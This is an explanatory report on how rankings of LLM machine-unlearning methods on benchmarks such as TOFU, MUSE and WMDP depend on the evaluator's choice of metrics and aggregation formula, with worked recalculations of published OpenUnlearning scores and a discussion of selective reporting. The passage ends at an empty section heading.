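# Analytic flexibility and selective reporting in machine unlearning evaluations

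## Machine unlearning and how its methods are ranked

Machine unlearning means altering a trained machine-learning model so that it behaves as though it had never been trained on some chosen part of its data. Someone may invoke a legal right to the deletion of personal data, a publisher may object to a model that can recite its books, or a developer may want to remove knowledge that would help a user build a weapon. Many methods now exist for large language models, and researchers score and rank them on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of data and tests. It is hard to tell from the scores alone how much a ranking reflects the methods and how much it reflects the decisions of whoever ran the comparison. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) ranked the same eight methods by two formulas and got two different winners.

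### The standard of perfect unlearning

The forget set is the data or knowledge that a method has to remove. The retain set is the data whose influence the model should keep, and utility is how well the model still performs on everything outside the forget set. One sure way to remove the forget set's influence is to replace the model with one trained from scratch on the retain set alone. Nothing in the forget set can have influenced this new model, called the retrained reference, so researchers use it as the standard of perfect unlearning.

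Other unlearning methods are needed because retraining takes so much computation. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, consider retraining generally infeasible for language models because the training data are too large and outside auditors have no access to proprietary datasets. Earlier work tried to reduce the computation. A scheme called SISA splits the training data into shards and trains a separate sub-model on each, so a deletion request requires retraining only the sub-models that used the data in question. But a developer has to build this in before training starts, and Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, judge it impractical for a model already in service.

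Most methods that papers now rank are therefore approximate. They adjust the finished model's weights with brief further training, which takes a tiny fraction of the compute needed for retraining. Formal guarantees that the result matches the retrained reference are impractical for language models, according to *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026), so evaluators must rely on indirect measurements.

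Benchmark designers use a workaround to get a reference to measure against. They take an existing model whose training data did not include the benchmark's material and fine-tune it (train it a little further) on the forget and retain sets together. Then they fine-tune a second copy of the starting model on the retain set only, and this copy serves as the retrained reference. "From scratch" here means from the shared starting model. Facts learned in a brief fine-tuning may not be stored in a model the same way as facts from its original training, and Dorna and colleagues concede that such set-ups may not reflect realistic learning or unlearning.

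### Deleting data and removing a capability

For a deletion request, the unlearned model should match the retrained reference, so a lower score on the forget set is not always better. In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model on BBC news articles, asked it questions about the articles in the forget set, and scored the overlap between its answers and the correct ones from 0 to 100. The original model scored 63.9. The retrained reference still scored 33.1, because a model trained without the data can give partly correct or sensible answers, as Yoon, Jun and No (2026) note in *Position*. Gradient ascent, a crude unlearning method, brought the score to 0.0, far below the reference.

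Gradient ascent ranks first if lower scores in that column are better, but its score is 33.1 points from the reference, farther than the 30.8 points for the original model, which had no unlearning. The gradient-ascent model also scored 0.0 on the retain set, so it was useless for anything else. Suppression this strong is over-unlearning, and it can defeat the purpose of deletion, because an attacker who finds that a model's error on some text is abnormally high can infer that the text was once in the training data.

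A developer who wants to remove a hazardous capability aims instead to leave as little of the knowledge as possible while preserving general ability. The target is a field of knowledge with no definite list of documents behind it, so there is no retrained reference model to match. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) defines success as lower accuracy on hazardous questions with scores on general tests intact. Each question has four options, so an unlearned model should score close to the 25% expected from blind guessing.

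Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the word "unlearning" for deletion and to give the suppression of capabilities another name. Mixing the two goals affects rankings because researchers apply methods and scores developed for one to the other. A method that ranks well when lower performance on the targeted material is better can rank poorly when the aim is to match a reference model.

### The methods

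Ordinary training makes the next word of the training text more probable. Gradient ascent reverses this adjustment on the forget set. If it runs for long, the model's output turns to gibberish, a failure that *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) calls catastrophic collapse. Several of the methods that recur in comparisons were designed to avoid this. Gradient difference (GradDiff) combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set to preserve utility. Negative preference optimization (NPO) also lowers the probability of the forget-set answers, but it measures that probability relative to the original model's and pushes less on an answer once the answer has become improbable, so collapse happens far more slowly. SimNPO is a variant of NPO that uses a constant instead of the comparison with the original model and adjusts for the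 length of the answer.

Other methods train the model to give a substitute answer. IdkNLL trains it directly on refusals such as "I don't know", and IdkDPO trains it to prefer a refusal to the true answer. AltPO uses similar preference training, but its substitutes are plausible alternative facts that the model itself generates.

RMU changes the internal representations that the model computes on the way to an output. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) describes it as pushing the representations of forget data towards a random vector while keeping those of retain data close to the original. UNDIAL lowers the original model's output score for the word that the model should forget, then trains the model to imitate the adjusted output.

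### The benchmarks

TOFU, short for Task of Fictitious Unlearning, consists of 20 question-and-answer pairs about each of 200 invented authors. The forget set covers 2, 10 or 20 of these authors. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) invented the authors so that a model could learn the facts only from the fine-tuning data. They report forget quality and model utility. Forget quality comes from a statistical test of whether the unlearned model and the retrained reference differ in how strongly they favour right answers over wrong ones. A high p-value (no detectable difference) counts as success. Model utility averages nine scores on the remaining invented authors, real authors and general facts. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the "de facto testbed" for language models, and *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) still uses it to compare six methods.

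MUSE has two forget sets of real text, BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels. It uses six criteria: no word-for-word copying, no knowledge of the content, no trace that the text was in the training data, preserved utility, stable performance as forget sets grow, and stable performance over successive requests. Yoon and colleagues point out that MUSE mixes two kinds of score. The privacy measure compares the unlearned model with the retrained reference, while a lower score simply counts as better for copying and knowledge.

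The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. The published version of *The WMDP Benchmark* contains 3,668 multiple-choice questions and also introduces the unlearning method RMU. RMU began as a tool for removing capabilities, but Dorna and colleagues have since ranked it on TOFU, which tests deletion.

### From trained model to published rank

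Suppose an evaluator wants to rank eight methods on TOFU. The work goes through seven steps, and the evaluator chooses something at every one.

1. Train. The evaluator fine-tunes a base model on all 200 authors and a second copy on the retained authors only. The choices are the base model, the size of the forget set and the training seed, which is the random number that fixes how the original model was trained.

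2. Unlearn. Each method runs on the trained model. The evaluator decides which rival methods to include, which unlearning seed to use (the random number that fixes one run of a method) and which data the methods may train on. In tests of models that handle images as well as text, *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) sets aside part of both the forget set and the retain set for testing, and notes that earlier work often gave the methods everything.

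3. Tune. Every method has hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate that someone must fix before a run. The evaluator chooses the tuning budget, meaning how many settings each method gets, and the score that decides which setting is best. Lee and colleagues used one learning rate for all their methods. Dorna and colleagues tried 27 settings for each.

4. Pick a checkpoint. Unlearning makes several passes, or epochs, over the forget set, and the model after any of them could be the one to report. Lee and colleagues stopped at the first epoch where utility fell below that of the retrained reference, or at the tenth if it never did. On the news articles this rule selected epoch 1 for gradient ascent, by which time utility was already zero. *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter* (2024) reports, for TOFU, whichever epoch had the best forget quality.

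5. Score. The evaluator chooses the metrics, the wording of the questions and the way the model generates its answers. Dorna and colleagues test on paraphrased questions because TOFU reuses its training questions. Even the goal can change here: Yoon and colleagues cite later papers that ran TOFU without the retrained reference and counted failure to reproduce the right answer as success.

6. Combine. Several scores have to become one. Maini and colleagues use the harmonic mean for utility, so that a single very low score drags the total down. Take a method that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 on three tests and a rival that scores 0.5 on each. The ordinary average puts the uneven method ahead, 0.63 to 0.50, and the harmonic mean puts it well behind, 0.25 to 0.50.

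7. Sort. The evaluator orders the methods and decides what to do about near-ties. There may also be a utility floor, the lowest utility at which an unlearned model is still admitted to the comparison.

Few of these choices have an agreed default. Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2024 that there was no consensus on the right metrics for forgetting or utility, and a year later Dorna and colleagues found no standard for which metrics should guide tuning and which should decide the final ranking. With only two reasonable options at each of the seven steps, an evaluator could run the comparison in 128 different ways.

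### Measuring the agreement between two rankings

The usual way to measure how much a choice changes a ranking is Kendall's tau, which compares the rankings produced with and without the change. Tau is the number of pairs of methods that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give -1, and unrelated rankings give values around 0.

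This small example uses three of the methods that Lee and colleagues ran on the news articles: GradDiff and two versions of NPO. One version of NPO adds training on the retain set, and the other penalizes departures from the original model's outputs on retain data. Both columns show overlap scores on the forget set, where lower is better.

| Method | Word-for-word copying | Answers to questions |
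|---|---|---|
| NPO with retain training | 1.2 | 54.6 |
| GradDiff | 4.9 | 31.0 |
| NPO with drift penalty | 26.9 | 49.0 |

The ranking by copying is NPO with retain training, GradDiff, then NPO with drift penalty. The ranking by answers is GradDiff, NPO with drift penalty, then NPO with retain training. Of the three pairs of methods, only GradDiff and NPO with drift penalty are in the same order in both rankings. The other two pairs are reversed, so tau is (1 - 2) / 3, or -0.33.

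Tau ignores the size of the gaps between scores, so when there are few methods, a small change in scores can shift it a lot. The two versions of NPO are 5.6 points apart on answers, and their 95% confidence intervals mostly overlap. If a new set of questions reversed their order, tau would go from -0.33 to 0.33. Tau also gives no extra weight to first place. With eight methods (28 pairs), swapping two neighbours lowers tau from 1 to 0.93 whether they are at the bottom of the table or at the top, where the swap changes the winner.

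### Who uses the rankings

The main users of these rankings are other researchers. A new method has to outperform older ones to count as progress, and Zhang and colleagues, for instance, present state-of-the-art results on TOFU as part of the case for NPO. Those results then influence which methods later papers try to beat. Dorna and colleagues report more than 20,000 downloads of the models they released with their benchmark. They also expect standardized comparisons to help companies adopt unlearning and respond promptly to requests for deletion or correction, but this is a stated aim, and there is little evidence that companies already choose methods this way.

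## Analytic flexibility and selective reporting defined

Analytic flexibility exists when there are several defensible ways to run and score the same comparison, whether or not anyone exploits them. An option is defensible if a competent researcher could justify it without knowing which method it favours. Psychologists call such choices researcher degrees of freedom, and *Degrees of Freedom in Planning, Running, Analyzing, and Reporting Psychological Studies* (Wicherts, Veldkamp and colleagues, 2016) lists 34 of them.

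Selective reporting means publishing only some of the results obtained, choosing them after seeing the results, and not disclosing the selection. Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021), in *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, give the example of an evaluator who scores methods on two performance measures and reports only one. Pawel, Kook and Reeve (2022), in *Pitfalls and Potentials in Simulation Studies*, consider trimming results for the reader's convenience questionable only when it serves the researchers' hopes for a particular method. The definition used here leaves out motive because readers can rarely observe it.

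### False positives from ordinary choices

The term "researcher degrees of freedom" comes from Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, who set out to prove something impossible with accepted methods. They had 20 students listen either to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or to an instrumental piece, then asked for their dates of birth. After adjustment for the age of each student's father, the Beatles group was nearly a year and a half younger, with a p-value of 0.040. (If the song had no effect, a gap this large would turn up about 4% of the time.)

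They then disclosed that they had tested 34 students, not 20, and had left a third song out of the write-up. They had also asked roughly a dozen questions and checked for significance after about every ten participants. Without the adjustment for father's age, the p-value was 0.33.

To measure how much such choices matter, they simulated 15,000 samples of random data with no real effect and 20 observations in each group. A test at the 5% level should give a false positive in 5% of these samples. The table shows the share of samples in which at least one permitted analysis did.

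| What the researcher is free to choose | False positives |
|---|---|
| Which of two related outcome measures to report, or their average | 9.5% |
| Whether to add 10 observations per group after a first look | 7.7% |
| Whether and how to adjust for gender | 11.7% |
| Which of three experimental conditions to compare | 12.6% |
| Outcome measure and extra observations | 14.4% |
| Outcome measure, extra observations and gender | 30.9% |
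| All four | 60.7% |

No single kind of flexibility raises the false-positive rate much above 12%, but together they raise it past 60%. An unlearning comparison also involves choices at several steps, so a little flexibility at each could add up in the same way. The percentages do not apply to unlearning rankings, because they describe significance tests, whereas a ranking always puts some method first.

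Simmons and colleagues blame analytic flexibility on ambiguity about the best choice, combined with the wish for a publishable result, rather than on dishonesty. In about 30 psychology articles, they found various cutoffs for discarding reaction times as "too fast", including 100, 150, 200 and 300 milliseconds. Each cutoff was defensible, so a researcher could sincerely justify whichever one gave the desired answer.

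They propose that authors list every variable and every condition, and introduce the list with the word "only". In an unlearning paper, the equivalent would be "we computed only these five metrics". To hide a sixth metric, an author would then have to write something false rather than just leave it out.

### One analysis can be enough

*The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) distinguishes four ways of testing data y, where φ stands for the choices made in the analysis and T for the test result. If only one test is possible, the result is T(y). If the researcher fixes the choices beforehand, it is T(y; φ). In "fishing", the researcher runs many analyses and reports the best. In the fourth case, the researcher runs a single analysis but would have made different choices had the data come out differently, so the result is T(y; φ(y)). Gelman and Loken believe that researchers mostly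 do this, and that when critics point it out, researchers take it as an accusation of fishing.

Gelman and Loken give the example of a study by Beall and Tracy, who reported that women at peak fertility were three times as likely to wear red or pink. Beall and Tracy replied that they had set out to test one specific hypothesis, and Gelman and Loken accept this. But a pattern in red alone or pink alone would also have fitted the hypothesis, so the data could have confirmed it in several ways even if the researchers ran only one test.

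The same thing can happen in unlearning when an author reads a handful of outputs before choosing a metric. Suppose the rival methods have produced gibberish, so the author scores fluency, and the new method wins. Had the rivals written fluent text that revealed the forget set, the author would have scored leakage instead, and the new method might have won on that. The author computed one metric and published it, so this is not selective reporting. But the new method had more than one chance to win, and a reader could not tell that from the paper.

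Gelman and Loken argue that a p-value is a statement about data that did not occur, so its calculation must include the rule for choosing an analysis. They admit that criticising people for what they would have done with other data may seem unfair. Many benchmark rankings come without p-values. For these, the equivalent question is how often a method no better than its rivals would come first under the whole procedure, including the author's way of choosing the metric.

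Analytic flexibility and selective reporting are most likely to mislead when real differences are small and measurements are noisy. Head, Holman and colleagues (2015) searched the text of published papers for *The Extent and Consequences of P-Hacking in Science* and concluded that p-hacking is widespread, but that its effect is probably weak relative to the real effects under study. These practices can change which method ranks first when methods are nearly tied, but are unlikely to when one method leads by a wide margin on every sensible metric.

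### Eight equally good methods

A short calculation shows how much a free choice of metric can help a new method. Suppose a paper compares its new method with seven others, and all eight are equally good, so luck alone decides which comes first on any metric. Suppose also that the metrics are independent, so winning on one doesn't change a method's chances on the others.

The new method has a 7/8 chance of missing first place on any given metric, so its chance of ranking first on at least one of five metrics is 1 - (7/8)^5, or about 49%. With ten metrics, the chance is about 74%. If the author had named one metric beforehand, the chance would have been 12.5%.

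Each of the other seven methods has the same 0.487 probability of coming first on at least one of the five metrics. On average, 3.9 of the eight methods (8 × 0.487) will do so, so nearly four research groups could each truthfully report a win.

Real metrics are correlated, which lowers these figures. A method's chance of ranking first on any single metric is still 1 in 8, but a method that ranks first on one tends to rank first on others too, so fewer methods rank first on at least one. If all five metrics were identical, a method's chance of ranking first on at least one would fall to 12.5%.

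When tests are partly correlated, geneticists can estimate how many independent tests the set is equivalent to. If all k tests have the same correlation r with each other, a formula in *A Comparison of Methods for Gene-Based Testing That Account for Linkage Disequilibrium* reduces to 1 + (k - 1)(1 - r²). Five metrics with correlations of 0.5 then count as 1 + 4 × 0.75, or four. The chance of at least one win drops from 49% to 1 - (7/8)^4, about 41%, and with ten such metrics it drops from 74% to about 64%. These figures are rough because the formula was meant for significance tests, not rankings.

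Some unlearning metrics agree so closely that an author would gain almost nothing by choosing among them. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) measures leaked knowledge by matching keywords, by comparing the meaning of outputs numerically, and by asking another language model to judge. The three sets of scores correlate above 0.99.

Other metrics trade off against each other. *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter* reports that more thorough unlearning generally reduces utility and has a moderate negative correlation with response quality. A method that tops one of two opposed metrics is unlikely to top the other, so the wins are spread over more methods and the chance of topping at least one metric rises. With five metrics, that chance is at most 5/8, or 62.5%, reached if no method ever tops two of them.

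### Problems that look similar

*Big little lies* (Stefan and Schönbrodt, 2023) gives the usual definition of p-hacking as a set of strategies for turning non-significant test results into significant ones, and lists 12 such strategies. Unlike p-hacking, selective reporting doesn't require a significance threshold, so an author can do it with a plain table of scores. TOFU's forget quality is a p-value, but an author reporting it wants a high value, whereas p-hacking aims for a low one.

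Hypothesising after the results are known, or HARKing, means presenting a hypothesis formed after seeing the results as if it had come first. Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, take the term from a 1998 article by the psychologist Norbert Kerr and apply it to researchers who test various ideas on a benchmark and publish the most promising. For example, an author might find that a method outperforms others only on paraphrased questions, then write an introduction that presents resistance to paraphrase as the original goal. This would mislead readers even if the paper reported every score.

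Random noise makes scores differ between runs even when the analysis is unchanged. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) combines 75 training seeds with ten unlearning seeds each and finds that results can be sensitive to the training seed. Averaging over more runs reduces this noise but does not resolve a disagreement between two metrics that measure different things. Researchers can exploit noise by running several seeds and publishing the best result, a form of selective reporting that Pawel and colleagues single out as particularly questionable.

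An invalid metric fails to measure what it should. Dorna and colleagues, for example, require at least that a metric be robust and track whether the model has the knowledge. Discarding metrics that fail such a test reduces flexibility, because they were never defensible options. But several valid metrics can remain and still give conflicting results.

Training on the test means letting the evaluation material shape the model, so that the model's score overstates how well it would do on new questions. The score is wrong even if it is the only one the author obtained. Choosing a method's settings by their test scores is partly training on the test and partly selective reporting, because the test influences the model and the author selects among results.

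### Four hard cases

An author who runs TOFU might report only forget quality and model utility, the two scores the benchmark's designers proposed. This is ordinary, since according to *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025), most earlier work relies on classical metrics that are often specific to a benchmark. If the author computed no other scores, there is no selective reporting, and following the designers even removes a choice. It is selective reporting if the author computed six more scores and left them out because they looked bad, although the published paper would be identical in both cases.

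Citing standard practice does not rule out analytic flexibility either. Beall and Tracy compared days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle with all other days, and defended that window as their field's standard definition of peak fertility. Gelman and Loken found another paper, in the same journal and year, that compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25.

An author who drops a metric after seeing its results, but discloses the change and the reason for it, is not reporting selectively under this definition. Nießl and colleagues accept a change of measure if the original does not produce meaningful results and the authors justify and document the change. Disclosure does not remove the worry about choices that depend on the data, however. Gelman and Loken describe a study of men's arm size and political attitudes in which the researchers removed two survey items as unreliable and openly said so. The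 effect was significant only after the removal.

Whether an exclusion is justified therefore depends on the reason given. *PrivUn* (2026), a benchmark for the removal of personal information, leaves out a metric called Min-K because it detects whether a text was in the training data, whereas the benchmark tests whether someone can extract personal details. That reason would hold whatever the scores were. *PrivUn* also gives a reason based on the scores, which is that a valid metric should have dropped clearly after unlearning. This reason is weaker because a score that stays high could also mean that the unlearning failed. Reporting the ranking with and without the disputed metric would let readers see whether the exclusion changed it. Simmons and colleagues ask for the same comparison when researchers exclude observations.

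The third author tries 50 settings for the new method and runs each rival once, at its defaults. The rivals have no hidden results, but the author saw and set aside 49 for the new method, so the paper fits the definition if it doesn't mention the search. If it states every method's tuning budget, the comparison is still unfair, but readers can discount it. *Tune It or Don't Use It* (2021) found evidence of under-tuned baselines in a neighbouring field, image classification with small training datasets. With proper tuning, the standard baseline beat its previously published scores by large margins, while the newly proposed methods' scores changed much less. By contrast, the organisers of a 2023 unlearning competition chose the settings of established methods by the final score itself, to give them a fair chance against the entries, as *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024) explains.

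In the last case, an author publishes every result, but the abstract mentions only the one table in which the new method wins. This is not selective reporting, because the paper omits no results, but it may have much the same effect on people who read only abstracts. Similarly, Simmons and colleagues favour making data public but do not consider it a solution, because readers should not have to rerun an analysis to learn that a result depends on one decision. Adding a clause such as "on two of nine metrics" to the abstract would fix the problem.

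### The argument in four premises

The case for distrusting a published ranking runs as follows.

1. Several ways of running and scoring the comparison are defensible.
2. They give different rankings.
3. Authors see results before they choose among them.
4. The results they did not choose go unreported.

If all four hold and authors prefer results that favour their own methods, published leads will on average be larger than the full set of results supports.

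There is an opportunity for selective reporting when researchers could defensibly have made other choices and those choices would change how methods rank. Anyone with the models and enough computing power can check both conditions, without knowing anything about the original authors. In unlearning, it is easy to show that defensible alternatives exist. Cianfarani and Cohen (2026), in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, still find "little standardization" in how researchers measure performance. Li, Thuraisingham and Wei (2025), in *MUBox*, reviewed 49 papers on unlearning in image classifiers and found significant variation in models, datasets, data splits and metrics, which they warn may favour certain methods.

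Analytic flexibility can change rankings, as when two formulas gave *OpenUnlearning* two different winners. In a more extreme example from medical statistics, Nießl and colleagues ranked 13 methods of predicting patients' survival under 288 combinations of reasonable options. Twelve of the 13 came first or second at least once. Researchers could exploit this without trying all 288 combinations. When Nießl and colleagues picked the most favourable option for each method one decision at a time, eight methods reached the best rank they had under any combination.

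Pawel and colleagues deliberately carried out the whole sequence. They invented a prediction method with no expected advantage, and in a comparison planned in advance it performed virtually the same as the standard method it was based on. They then altered the simulated data until the new method beat some rivals, removed the standard method from the comparison, and reported only the conditions that favoured the new method, which made it look superior. This shows that such conduct would work, but not how common it is.

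Rerunning experiments cannot establish whether researchers made their analytic choices after seeing results or left other results out, because these are facts about what the researchers did and in what order. Multiverse analysis, which runs every defensible combination of analytic choices, can show that a ranking is fragile but not how researchers arrived at it. Missing code does not prove either practice, but it makes checking harder, and 30.6% of the papers in the *MUBox* review did not supply the code needed to reproduce their experiments. Nießl and colleagues suspect that researchers often make their choices after seeing results, but they call this a conjecture and add that a reader has no way to check.

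Evidence of what researchers did has to come from elsewhere, such as logs of every run, a dated preregistration, or the researchers' own admissions. Simmons and colleagues cite a survey in which about 70% of behavioural scientists admitted to using interim results to decide when to stop collecting data. Bell and Kampman suggested in 2021 that the machine learning community could easily survey its own research practices.

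Choosing an analysis after seeing results and leaving results out can also occur separately. If authors choose after seeing results but publish all of them, readers can allow for the choice themselves. If a page limit leads authors to decide in advance which results to omit, readers learn less, but the omission does not systematically favour the new method. Gelman and Loken worry about a case in which authors choose an analysis in light of the data but have no unreported results, because they never ran the alternatives. Such a paper can still overstate the new method's lead, even though it is free of selective reporting in the strict sense.

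## Choosing the metrics and the formula that combines them

Dorna and colleagues ranked eight unlearning methods on TOFU using two formulas, which produced different winners. One put SimNPO first and GradDiff last, and the other put GradDiff first and SimNPO sixth. Both rankings used the same experiments, which tested one tuned version of each method on a Llama 3.2 model with one billion parameters and a forget set of 20 authors (400 questions). The component scores are public, so anyone can work out how much the ranking depends on which scores are included and how they are combined.

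### Three families of score

Memorisation scores measure how much of the forget set the model can still produce or recognise. Dorna and colleagues use four, which did well in their own test of metrics:

- Exact memorisation is the share of words in the correct answer that the model would itself pick next, given the question and the answer so far.
- Extraction strength depends on the shortest opening from which the model completes the rest of the answer exactly. If it needs the first 5 words of a 20-word answer, the score is 1 - 5/20, or 0.75.
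- Paraphrased probability is the probability that the model gives to a reworded correct answer.
- The truth ratio, in the version used here, is the probability of the reworded correct answer divided by the combined probability of that answer and a wrong one.

They subtract each score from 1, so a high memorisation score means that the model remembers little.

Privacy scores measure whether an attacker could tell that the forget set was in the training data. Dorna and colleagues run four membership inference attacks, which use a model's confidence to guess whether a text was in its training data. Each attack's privacy score, from 0 to 1, measures how closely its result on the unlearned model matches that on the retrained reference. Both too little and too much unlearning lower the score.

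The utility score combines TOFU's model utility with fluency, which a gibberish detector measures on the model's answers to questions about the forget set. Dorna and colleagues divide by the original model's scores, so the original gets a score of 1.

The total is the harmonic mean of the three family scores, 3 / (1/M + 1/P + 1/U). Each family score is also a harmonic mean, and one input to the utility score, TOFU's model utility, is itself a harmonic mean. The total therefore combines 18 measurements into a single number.

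Later papers have varied these metrics and the way they are combined. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) keeps the same framework and three-way harmonic mean, but replaces the paraphrased probability with another probability score and defines the truth ratio differently. *KUDA* (2026) also uses the TOFU benchmark, but summarizes forgetting with a composite score called Forget Efficacy. Aggregate scores from different papers are therefore not comparable, even when the benchmark is the same.

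### One set of experiments, two winners

This table shows the published scores. The last column is the harmonic mean of memorisation and utility only.

| Model | Memorisation | Privacy | Utility | All three | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
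| IdkNLL | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| IdkDPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |
| Retrained reference | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Original model | 0.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The two rankings put 6 of the 28 pairs of methods in the same order and 19 in opposite orders. The other 3 pairs are tied at 0.15 in the first ranking. Kendall's tau is therefore (6 - 19) / 28, or -0.46, which is about halfway between 0 for unrelated rankings and -1 for reversed ones. The usual correction for ties divides by the square root of 25 × 28 instead of by 28, which gives -0.49.

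GradDiff moves the most because its privacy score is almost zero. Its three-way harmonic mean is 3 / (1.03 + 333 + 1.27), so the privacy term, 333, almost entirely determines the total and the memorisation score hardly affects it. Without privacy, the total depends only on GradDiff's memorisation score, which is the best of all the methods, and its utility, which is tolerable.

Some of the other places in the first ranking mean little. SimNPO leads RMU by 0.53 to 0.52. Four methods, including AltPO, have totals of 0.14 or 0.15. If AltPO's privacy score were 0.07 instead of 0.06, its total would rise to about 0.18, clearly ahead of the other three.

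Dorna and colleagues' tuning may also have lowered GradDiff's position in the first ranking. They chose each method's settings by the harmonic mean of memorisation and utility, leaving out privacy because a developer would normally have no retrained reference model from which to compute it. The table therefore shows the version of GradDiff that scored best on the second formula, and a gentler version might have scored better on the first.

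Dorna and colleagues published both rankings, so none of this is selective reporting. They say that choosing the ideal way to rank methods is beyond their scope, and in their conference slides they call the ranking of methods "highly variable". But the ranking with SimNPO on top is in the body of the paper and the other is in an appendix, so a casual reader could easily learn of only one winner.

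### Seven choices of score

Three families of scores can be selected in seven ways: each alone, any two together, or all three. The results below were calculated for this report from the published columns, using the harmonic mean throughout. Small differences from the published totals come from rounding.

| Scores included | Winner | Winner's total | Reference's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.31 |
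| Privacy | SimNPO | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Utility | SimNPO | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Memorisation and privacy | RMU | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Memorisation and utility | GradDiff | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| Privacy and utility | SimNPO | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| All three | SimNPO | 0.53 | 0.57 |

For example, the harmonic mean of RMU's memorisation and privacy scores is 2 / (1/0.47 + 1/0.50), or 0.48. SimNPO's is 2 / (1/0.32 + 1/0.63), or 0.42, and GradDiff's is 0.006.

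Three of the eight methods win under at least one selection of metrics, but several of these selections are hard to defend. If only utility counted, the original model would get full marks despite having forgotten nothing. If only memorisation counted, a model that produces only gibberish would score well. Scoring on memorisation and privacy together, the only selection under which RMU wins, would not penalise a method for ruining the rest of the model.

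For a deletion request, the last column provides a further check, because the retrained reference should beat every method. When the total leaves out privacy, six of the eight methods outscore the reference, and GradDiff's total is nearly twice as high. The formula rewards over-unlearning, which is suppressing the forget set well beyond the point that the reference reaches.

The published table partly hides this. It gives the reference's total without privacy as 0.58, so only four methods appear to outscore it. But the reference's memorisation and utility scores give 2 / (1/0.31 + 1/0.99), or 0.47, and rounding could not raise that above 0.48. The 0.58 was probably carried over from the first table, since the three-score formula gives about that value.

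The reference beats all eight methods in three of the seven rows: privacy alone, privacy with utility, and all three scores. SimNPO ranks first among the eight methods in each of these rows. For deletion, the choice of scores therefore matters less than the two published rankings suggest, at least for this model and forget set. Most of the disagreement comes from selections that fail the basic check that the reference should beat every method.

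### Harmonic mean, arithmetic mean or minimum

Choosing the formula is separate from choosing the scores. Like Maini and colleagues, *Spectral Unlearning* uses the harmonic mean so that a strong score cannot hide a weak one. That aim is reasonable, but some formulas penalize a weak score more heavily than the harmonic mean does, and others less. Here are four formulas, again calculated from the published columns, with all three scores included.

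| Formula | First | Second | GradDiff | Reference's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | SimNPO, 0.65 | GradDiff, 0.59 | 2nd | 0.77 |
| Geometric mean | SimNPO, 0.59 | RMU, 0.52 | 8th | 0.67 |
| Harmonic mean | SimNPO, 0.53 | RMU, 0.52 | 8th | 0.57 |
| Minimum | RMU, 0.47 | SimNPO, 0.32 | 8th | 0.31 |

The arithmetic mean lifts GradDiff from last to second, because (0.97 + 0.003 + 0.79) / 3 is 0.59 and a privacy score near zero can lower the mean by at most a third of the maximum score. The minimum uses only each method's lowest score. SimNPO's lowest is 0.32, for memorisation, so RMU overtakes it. But the reference model, which was never trained on the data, scores 0.31 on memorisation. SimNPO therefore loses its place for a memorisation score close to the reference's, and the reference ranks below both methods.

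The harmonic mean passes the check in this table, but the formula does not guarantee this. A hypothetical method with a memorisation score of 0.90, a privacy score of 0.50 and perfect utility would get 0.73, well above the reference's 0.57. This can happen because the memorisation score always rises as the model remembers less, while the privacy score rises as the model gets closer to the reference.

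*AI Engram* (2026) avoids this conflict. It also uses the harmonic mean, but it rescales exact memorisation so that a model scores best when it matches the retrained reference. Any gap in either direction lowers the score, and a gap as large as the original model's gets the worst score.

The memorisation column above can be rescaled in the same way, with the reference's 0.31 as the target. The harmonic mean of this rescaled score and utility, with no privacy score, is 0.98 for SimNPO, 0.82 for UNDIAL, 0.54 for RMU, and zero for GradDiff and AltPO. So leaving out privacy put GradDiff first only because none of the remaining scores penalised it for overshooting the target.

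An easy safeguard is to report the results under several formulas. *MAAT* (2026) does this for five methods, using a linear score, a geometric mean and a harmonic mean of forgetting and retention rates. The paper's own method scores highest under all three. The other methods score less consistently. One has a moderately positive linear score on a Llama model but scores almost zero under the other two formulas because it retains nearly nothing.

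Component scores are sometimes more informative than any total. *OPEN-MMUNLEARNING* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) compared ten methods on models that handle both images and text. Gradient difference and a method called MIP-Editor tied for the highest overall score, but gradient difference was better at forgetting and MIP-Editor preserved more utility. A slight change in how the total weighted forgetting and utility could therefore have put either method alone in first place.

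### When leaving out privacy is justified

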